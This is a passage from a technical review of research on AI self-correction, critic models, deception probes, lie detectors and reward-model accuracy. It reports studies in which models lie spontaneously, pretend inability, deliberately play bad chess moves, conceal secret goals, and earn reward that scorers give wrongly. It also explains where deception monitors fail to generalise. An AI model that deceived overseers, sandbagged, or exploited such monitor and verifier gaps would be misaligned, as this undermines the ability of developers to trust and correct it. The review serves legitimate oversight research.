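A single familiar word can therefore do great damage, even when the input is ordinary and the history is short. The model gives the earlier estimate too much weight, much as the clean-trained rules did in the linear example. But a system that discards the previous label loses useful information. On ambiguous clips, a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points across three models and two sets of recordings.

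Unfamiliarity and imitation are harder to separate in the running-total task. There is some evidence for imitation, because a wrong total looks like any other number and larger models, which usually cope better with unusual input, were also affected. But a long series of sums that do not add up is also rare in training text. Separating the two explanations would require histories that are just as unusual but contain no errors. Serval's irrelevant text comes close, and it caused a first mistake in the count, which the model then carried forward. Both explanations may therefore apply to the same run.

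The speech models improved when they were trained to produce correct output after their own mistakes. This training would help whether the mistakes had been unfamiliar to the models or the models had been imitating them, so the improvement also leaves the cause uncertain. It does show that the weakness is not built into models that predict one token at a time.

### What the simple tasks leave out

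In the running-total and ledger tasks, every step has one right answer, and the model doesn't choose what to do next. On a real project, a model can take several good routes and often gets feedback, such as an error message from a failed program. Feedback may help it notice a mistake, but a bad choice of route may cause problems that the simple tasks don't test. The planted errors are also artificial. Real errors are likely to be concentrated in difficult steps, and the steps that follow may be difficult too.

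Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work. They read records of failed runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many actions, and counted failures in which the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. These made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks.

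These figures suggest that the problem is common, but they don't establish its cause. An agent may repeat a failed search because the earlier failure is in its history, or because it misunderstood the task from the start. To tell which, an experimenter would have to replace the mistaken steps in those records with correct ones and rerun the agent from there. That is difficult when it isn't clear which steps were mistaken, and Sinha and colleagues say judging this was partly subjective.

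## Critics, self-correction and monitors trained on staged examples

When a system works in many steps, something has to catch its mistakes before they spread. The model can be told to check its own answer, or a separate overseer can check it, such as a critic that reviews code or a monitor that looks for lies. Training an overseer takes examples of failure with reliable labels, which are hard to collect from naturally occurring failures because most outputs contain no serious mistake, and a person can spend most of an hour reviewing one that does and still miss it.

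Developers therefore often stage the failures. They put a bug into working code, change a step in a correct calculation, or instruct a model to lie. The labels are certain, because whoever staged a failure knows what and where it is. In use, however, the overseer is applied to failures that nobody staged, so the main danger is drift in the cases rather than errors in the training labels.

### Correcting old attempts and new ones

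Asking a model to check its own answers without training it to do so can lower its accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of mathematics problems and then asked for a second attempt at each. The prompt said that there might be an error in the first attempt, but not whether there was one. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed 15.8% of all answers from right to wrong and only 4.6% from wrong to right.

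Several earlier papers had reported gains from prompting models to correct themselves. Kumar and colleagues point out that two of them used the correct answers during the correction step and another started from weak prompts, which left more room for improvement. Knowing which answers are wrong makes a large difference. If Gemini had revised only its wrong answers, with the same success rate, its accuracy would have risen to 57.2%, but this would have required a clean signal of which answers were wrong, which is usually missing in use.

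The researchers then trained the model on corrections. They paired wrong answers it had given with right answers to the same problems, and taught it to produce the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Its second attempts were now slightly better than its first, but mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, and it corrected barely more wrong answers than before.

To find out why, they measured the correction rate throughout training, using a fixed set of first attempts from the model before training and a new set from the model at each point. The model got better at correcting the fixed attempts, even slightly on problems outside the training set. It got worse at correcting its own new attempts because it had learned to correct the mistakes of an earlier version of itself, and training had since changed its answers.

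A test on programming gave a similar result. After the same kind of training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by an older Google model, up from 47.3%. But revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas before the training, revision had raised it from 53.7% to 56.7%. The two tests used different programming problems, so the mathematics experiment is the cleaner comparison.

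### Rewarding a better second attempt

Reinforcement learning should remove this drift, because the model practises on-policy, on its own current first attempts, while an answer key supplies a clean reward. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both attempts became more accurate and the difference between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

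Their solution has two stages:

1. The model earns reward for right second attempts, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving the first attempt, and it keeps making mistakes that it can practise on.
2. The model earns reward for both attempts, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) for the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns α, spoiling a right one costs α, and a second attempt that is no better or worse than the first earns no bonus.

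The table shows the results on mathematics, with the last two columns as shares of all answers.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than the first, and after training it scored 4.4 points higher. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The trained model still corrected only about one in seven of its wrong first attempts. On programming, the method did more to improve correction itself. The second attempt added 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before training, mostly because the model corrected more programs.

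Removing the first stage halved the gain on mathematics to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with imitation of successful corrections also cut the gain to 2.2 points, and final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4%. On-policy practice was therefore necessary for the full result but not sufficient. These results cover only one round of correction, because Kumar and colleagues did not train for more.

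### Planted errors that match the real ones

Training on fixed corrections might have failed only because it covered the wrong mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting errors that closely matched a model's real ones. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where developers randomly shift the camera's position in the training data and teach the driving model to steer back into the lane.

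The experiments used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 by 4 Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model learned from correct worked solutions. The other learned from a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by a fixed phrase admitting the mistake and then by the correct step. The training taught the model to produce the admission and the correction but not the error.

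For multiplication, Wu and colleagues designed the planted errors after inspecting real ones. Half of those in addition steps, for example, were missing or extra carries. They took 100 real mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step. In 95% to 99% of cases, the planted errors included the exact real mistake.

In the correction test, each model continued a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. On multiplication, Gemma admitted 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen still admitted 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen admitted 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. That is the largest drop, but the coverage test used only multiplication, so Gemma's result is better evidence that coverage is not enough. The real errors came from the version of each model trained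 on correct solutions, which is closely related to the tested model but not identical to it.

The training raised accuracy on Sudoku by about 10 percentage points for two of the three models. The gains on multiplication were below 5 points.

The planted errors probably failed because they fell on random steps, while real errors fall on steps that the model gets wrong. Suppose a planted error changes 1234 × 7 = 8638 to 1234 × 7 = 8648. A model that can do this multiplication can detect the error by comparing the written number with the one it would have produced. This shortcut catches most planted errors but not the model's own mistakes, since the number it would have produced is then the wrong one. Consistent with this, Qwen repeated the original error in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a real one. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, so this explanation is untested.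 They did rule out one alternative, that checking a step was as hard as doing it, because recognition also fell on Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar difference between planted and natural errors in 14 larger models that do not write out long reasoning. Each model received the same planted error twice, once in the user's message and once as the beginning of its own answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

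1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in correct answers when the error was the model's own rather than the user's, was 64.5%. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's would do so in only about 28% when the error was its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could correct these errors but usually did not.

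With natural errors, ability seems to be a bigger obstacle. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, but this measure uses planted errors, so we can't infer from it how many more natural errors the model would catch.

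### Mistakes in pretraining

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that planted mistakes were much more useful in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A computer program wrote the training text, which consisted of school mathematics problems with many linked quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The most common mistake on these problems is to start computing a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted false starts of this kind, each followed by a marker meaning "go back".

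On one set of problems that needed more steps than any in training, a model trained on error-free text reached 78% accuracy, and a model trained on text with a 50% chance of a false start at each step reached 94%. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the second had seen fewer problems. Learning to make mistakes from the false starts was not a serious problem. When the training text had a 20% chance of a false start at each step, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

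Adding the same examples after pretraining was less successful. The researchers took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on these examples with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the weights did improve accuracy, but only with so many examples that it amounted to more pretraining.

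The stage of training may therefore explain part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result, since they started from finished models. The kind of mistake may also matter, because a model can recognise a false start by looking for the missing quantities earlier in the text but has to redo the sum to recognise a wrong carry. Neither study tried the other's task, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

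Ye and colleagues also tested how well a small classifier could detect false starts from the internal state of a model trained on error-free text. Across all possible quantities, the classifier was 99% accurate at judging whether the model was ready to compute each one, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Overall accuracy was still high because real mistakes were rare among the test cases. When the researchers used the classifier to make the model rewrite suspicious steps, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about 2 points. The same procedure gave a much larger gain with a perfect detector.

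### Planted and natural bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write comments on problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, they checked that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings supplied the human feedback for reinforcement learning.

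Planting the bugs made the rankings more reliable. Without a known bug, a contractor may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct, or may overlook a serious problem that every critique has missed. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so the critic learns less from critiques of them.

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced and a human rater had already reported. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and in 63% on natural bugs. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, so the lower figure may reflect better human critiques rather than a worse performance by the critic.

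A comparison between models is more informative. On natural bugs, the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had received much more training. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT with about as much training as the critic. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this version and made fewer false complaints, so practice on planted bugs did carry over to natural ones.

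In automated scoring, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' rankings were to blame, since contractors agreed with each other less often when they had no known bug to refer to. In this case, having reliable labels mattered more than having natural code.

The natural test set contains only bugs that a person had already caught, but a critic is most useful for bugs that people miss. To look for such errors, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The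 critique may have influenced some of these judgements, but the result suggests that the critic can find natural errors that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues still list the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds of bug more directly. The benchmark tests models that review Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had introduced while writing the code, and a version with a planted bug. Each planted bug was a single small change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models reviewed the versions one at a time and judged whether each was correct.

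Over all models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The difference was in this direction for ten of the twelve models. Because the designs were matched, harder circuits can't explain it. Mahmud suggests that a planted change affects one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right. The reviewers had no training on planted bugs, so the result shows that planted bugs make an easier test but doesn't show whether training on them makes a reviewer worse.

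The planted bugs did not distort the false-alarm rate, as reviewers rejected 22% of the correct versions in one comparison and 21% in the other. Over the full benchmark of 114 pairs, false alarms were much more common than missed bugs. Reviewers rejected 325 correct versions and accepted 59 faulty ones. One model rejected 59% of correct versions, so it would have caught many bugs by rejecting so often, without understanding them.

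Tests on natural bugs can also mislead when nobody has checked the labels. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found that in six of them the "faulty" version was logically sound and had failed its test because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed.

Planted errors can look real. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to distinguish real bugs from ones that a language model had planted, and were right only 55% of the time. Results were more mixed in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), where a model inserted contradictions into research papers. Human raters thought only 8% of a sample sounded obviously machine-written, but 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. An automated reviewer could use that poor fit as a clue. Even a planted error that looks real may be easier to find than a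 natural one, so developers need to compare detection rates for planted and natural errors as well as their appearance.

### Probes trained on scripted lies

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes take little compute to run, and companies such as Google use them to monitor deployed models. The examples used to train probes usually come from scripts or other language models, because labelled examples of real misbehaviour are scarce.

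Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured how well probes transfer from scripted lies to spontaneous ones in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompt for scripted lies told the model to deceive the user, while the prompt for spontaneous lies only described a situation with an incentive to deceive. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the probes' accuracy on lies and on honest answers.

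| Trained on | Tested on scripted lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A developer who tested the first probe only on scripted lies would think it perfect. On spontaneous lies, it scored 0.89, a loss of 11 points, but training on spontaneous lies would have avoided only 4 of them. The rest of the loss came from the spontaneous cases being harder or from errors in their labels. The 0.89 is also the best score among several variants, and choosing that variant required testing on spontaneous examples.

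The loss was much greater when the probe had to identify the type of lie. A probe trained on scripted lies recognised all the scripted fabrications and omissions, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It classified nearly all the honest answers correctly, so most of its mistakes were lies that it missed or assigned to the wrong type. A probe trained on spontaneous lies recognised 93% of the spontaneous fabrications and 77% of the spontaneous omissions.

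Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious scripted kind. Another possibility is that the noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. A language model had labelled the spontaneous answers, and in a check its labels matched a person's in 82% to 85% of cases. The experiment tested one model on scenarios written by another, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

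*Rift* (2026) found better transfer. A probe trained on lies told in role-play also detected lies from a bluffing game, and one trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in four other languages. However, the bluffing game also asks the model to make the user believe something false, so these results show that a probe can transfer between kinds of requested lies but don't cover lies that nobody requested. A check on whether answer length explained the transfer between model families gave mixed results.

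Probes aimed at a particular kind of deception have had uneven success. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared such probes on synthetic examples of 16 kinds of deception. For only 8 of the 16 was the probe aimed at that kind among the three best at detecting it. Many probes easily detected several of the kinds, which suggests that they were partly detecting something the kinds have in common.

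How far a probe transfers also depends on what it is meant to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each of these three concepts covered four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, these included unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first with synthetic conversations and then with real ones. The table gives the median AUROC.

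| Concept | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

On real conversations, the probes for instruction following did little better than guessing on kinds of examples they had not trained on. Both the training and test examples were real, so artificial data can't explain this failure. For all three concepts, the probes needed only about 7 to 17 examples of a single kind to make half of their possible progress on it. Checkervarty concludes that developers need examples of many kinds for a concept such as instruction following, but that one kind may be nearly enough for high-stakes situations.

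### Lie detectors trained on a model's own lies

If scripted lies cause the problem, training on a model's own lies might solve it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The lies included false statements about facts, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, pretended inability, and false explanations of how the model had reached an answer.

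A false statement counts as a lie only if the model has the right information. To check this, the researchers first asked a question neutrally, then asked it again under some pressure, such as a role that gave the model a reason to deny the truth. If the answers conflicted, another model, GPT-5, reviewed the case with full information about the truth. This review changed about 25% of the labels.

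Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a conversation. They trained each detector on half of the types of lie and tested it on both halves. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

Neither combining more datasets nor training for longer helped. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples and was limited to the types included in training. Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on cases where a model claimed it couldn't read pictures made of text characters also detected deliberately bad chess moves, since both involve a pretended inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

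The models themselves produced the lies used in both training and testing. Only the subject changed, and that removed most of the benefit of training. Luikham's experiment changed the source of the lies but kept the same two types. On spontaneous lies, the probe trained on scripted lies had an AUROC of 0.92, and the one trained on spontaneous lies had 0.98. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new type of lie can lower a detector's performance more than training on scripted instead of spontaneous lies. Hopkins and colleagues did not report a matched comparison with detectors trained only on scripted lies, so training on a model's own lies may still have some advantage.

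Errors in the labels could explain part of the drop. If 10% of labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.90. For its score to fall to between 0.75 and 0.70, 25% to 30% of the labels would have to be wrong at random. Some categories may have error rates close to this. In samples of ten cases, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 70% of false explanations and 60% of lies in games. But a detector can also learn systematic labelling errors, which would raise its score on the types it trained on without making it better at detecting lies.

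Some of the lies may also involve no internal sign of lying for the detector to find. When a model follows a hint in the prompt but gives a different reason for its answer, it may have no access to the real cause. A model playing a company spokesperson may represent the situation as acting rather than lying. In such cases, a detector can still score well in training by learning to recognize the setting.

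A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in detecting its own lies with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. The models also judged transcripts better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Prompting may therefore be a better starting point than a specialised detector for developers with access to a strong model. However, Hopkins and colleagues tested the models only in controlled settings, not on lies told during real use.

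### Training a model to admit mistakes

The most natural examples may be the wrong choice for training honesty. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method that trains a model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. Earlier work found that this training makes models more willing to reveal hidden goals in quite different situations.

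The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on two versions of the data with the same questions. The off-policy version used wrong answers the model had never given in ten tries, while the on-policy version used the model's own mistakes. The researchers expected the on-policy version to teach the model to admit mistakes while preserving what it already knew.

In one test, the researchers prompted each trained model to defend an answer and hide any mistake in it, then asked whether the answer was truthful. The off-policy model confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference for the on-policy model was 5 points, no better than without training. In another test, each model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. When asked directly, the off-policy model admitted the goal in nearly every case, while the on-policy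 model admitted it much less often.

After off-policy training, GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 11% after on-policy training. Half of the training conversations begin with a wrong answer, so the model learns to give wrong answers as well as to confess them. In on-policy training, those answers are mistakes the model already tends to make, so it has fewer correct answers to unlearn.

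Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty, and the results supported neither. The first was that on-policy training failed because the model believed its own mistakes. If so, mistakes that it rarely made should have worked better than mistakes that it made often, but the two kinds gave nearly the same result. The second was that the model had learned to reject only its own answers, but both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that they would not have given themselves. The cause remains unknown, and the evidence comes from one model and mostly from a single training run of each version. Because of the factual errors, Chaurasia and colleagues recommend the off-policy method only for auditing a model, not for training one that people will use.

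## Measurements of reward models and verifiers in use

Developers use reward models and verifiers to train models and to choose among their answers, so they need to know how often these scorers are wrong. The usual check is an audit, which compares the scorer's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs with those of a more reliable method, such as human review or a larger set of tests.

Audits report several measures of a verifier's accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs it rejects, so neither depends directly on how many outputs are right. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, does. Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether outputs are right.

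### Answer checkers

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers but reject many right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 model answers. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

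Three widely used checkers had a precision above 99% on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder datasets. The share accepted fell below 60% on general science questions.

*TinyV* (2025) looked at rejected answers instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. This is compatible with the lower error rate above. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a checker rejects 14% of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones, about 11 of its 31 rejections are mistakes.

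A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them.

### Test suites and model judges

Test suites more often err by accepting faulty programs. One task in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a solution that also cuts off everything after the decimal point, yet passes the original tests because they contain only whole numbers. An extended version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success by a maximum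 of 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts they had.

Tests for larger tasks have similar gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix reported faults in real software. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan (2026) in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That is the share of tasks with a loophole the attacker could find, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass may be much lower.

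The extended tests are also imperfect. Zhang (2026) inspected programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, another set of short tasks, but failed the extended ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, only about half of these apparent false positives were actually wrong.

Language models acting as judges also tend to accept too much. The first two rows below come from one study of the same benchmark, and the third from a separate study. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates, and J is calculated from them.

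| Scorer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern, but its test used artificially altered wrong answers. Planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, so the rate for a model's own mistakes may be higher than 2.0%.

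Some judges accept responses with no content. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on responses that consisted only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening, such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may accept fewer such responses. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) estimated that a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

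Whether a scorer tends to reject right answers or accept wrong ones depends mostly on what it checks. An answer checker accepts a wrong answer only if it happens to match the reference, but it can reject a right answer written in one of the many forms its rules do not cover. A test suite runs a program on selected inputs, so it accepts a correct program however it is written, but it also accepts a faulty one if none of those inputs triggers the fault. A judge has to find a mistake in the text, and it may not detect one in a wrong solution that looks plausible.

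The same kind of scorer can therefore err in the opposite direction when it checks something else. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the reference solution. One checker in Xin's audit accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Even a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, shows only that a proof fits the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof may solve the wrong problem.

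### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

An audit on the scorer's training data says little about a policy that writes different answers. Let V(x, y) be the verdict on answer y to prompt x, and r\*(x, y) the correct verdict. The two accuracies are

A_train = P(V(x, y) = r\*(x, y)), with y drawn from the training data

A_π = P(V(x, y) = r\*(x, y)), with y drawn from the current policy π

For a reward model that gives scores instead of verdicts, the corresponding measure is how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one. A_π can change while the scorer stays the same.

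*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) explains why a reward model's small average error on the original model's answers does not guarantee a good policy. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

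Suppose every answer deserves a score of 0, but the reward model gives a 3 to one in a thousand of the original model's answers. It scores the other 99.9% correctly. With β at 0.5, the overrated answers become about 400 times as likely relative to the others. They then make up 29% of the policy's output, so the reward model scores only 71% of that output correctly.

Real scorers also do worse when they judge stronger models. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each of 15 language models judged solutions written by all 15, without seeing a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B's solutions, J could therefore be at most 0.17, even if the judge accepted every correct one.

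The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so harder problems do not explain the fall. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while stronger models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which left fewer signs of error. A Qwen judge might also share blind spots with another Qwen model, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend. The comparison was across different models, not across stages of one policy's training, so the size of the fall may not carry over to a training run.

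The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the false negative rate in this study was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, and attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve.

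There is less evidence from within training runs. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which a process reward model, which scores single reasoning steps, lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. In another run, the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found that the drift depended on the judge. As a policy learned to meet more criteria on a medical checklist, the share of newly credited criteria that it had not actually met rose from 39% to 65% under a weak judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. In Zhang's study, the faulty MBPP tests did not accept more wrong programs over 800 steps.

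*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Its judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They also scored all 25,600 answers produced during training, 256 per step, against an answer key.

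They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers. Over the run, the error was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for a judge with the same underlying model that read its probabilities in the standard way. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to earn undeserved reward.

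The judge did less well in a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was right, but only 17% of answers were. The adjustment was based on answers of mixed difficulty and did not suit a set in which most answers were wrong.

These results show that calibration can survive some drift, but the test was mild. The policy was much smaller than the judge, the main run was short, and the policy's accuracy on a standard test rose by less than five percentage points. The company that built the judge carried out the study, with only one training run per reward.

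### Human and sampled step labels

For process reward models, even the training labels may be estimates. People can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. The usual substitute is to give the solution up to a certain step to a language model, called the completer, and have it finish the problem K times. If a(k) is the final answer of the k-th continuation and a\* is the correct answer, the estimate for step t is

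ĉₜ = (number of continuations with a(k) = a\*) / K

A "soft" label uses this share directly, while a "hard" label marks the step as right if at least one continuation succeeds. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, point out that the estimate measures the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is right. A good completer may correct a wrong step, and a poor one may fail after a right step.

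Suppose a completer has a 10% chance of success after a certain step. With eight continuations, the hard label is "right" with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The probability is the same whether the step was wrong and the completer sometimes repaired it, or the step was right and the rest of the problem was difficult. More continuations do not separate the two cases, since with 64 the label would be "right" 99.9% of the time in both.

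Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels from the PRM800K dataset. Across seven completers, the two agreed in only 61% to 67% of cases. Larger completers were not clearly better. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5% agreement, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

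Part of the disagreement comes from mistakes that the completer later repaired. Agreement for one completer rose from 61% to 71% when another language model discounted continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question. The human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K labels are wrong. If so, even a perfect labeller would agree with only about 80% of them.

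Ding and colleagues found both kinds of error using 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Completers placed the first mistake too early mainly on problems that they rarely solved. A strong Qwen completer placed it too late mainly on problems that it usually solved, as one would expect if it was repairing mistakes.

Using a reward model trained on uncorrected hard labels can be worse than using none. Xie and colleagues had a policy answer each problem in four mathematics benchmarks eight times and used reward models to pick the best answer. The answers picked by a reward model trained on uncorrected hard labels were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the policy's single most likely answer and 75.8% for a majority vote among the eight. A perfect scorer would have reached 81.8%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight answers was right.

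### Choosing among many samples

Picking one answer from several is the simplest use of a scorer, because it does not change the policy. A developer can generate answers until the verifier accepts one. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

P(right | accepted) = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

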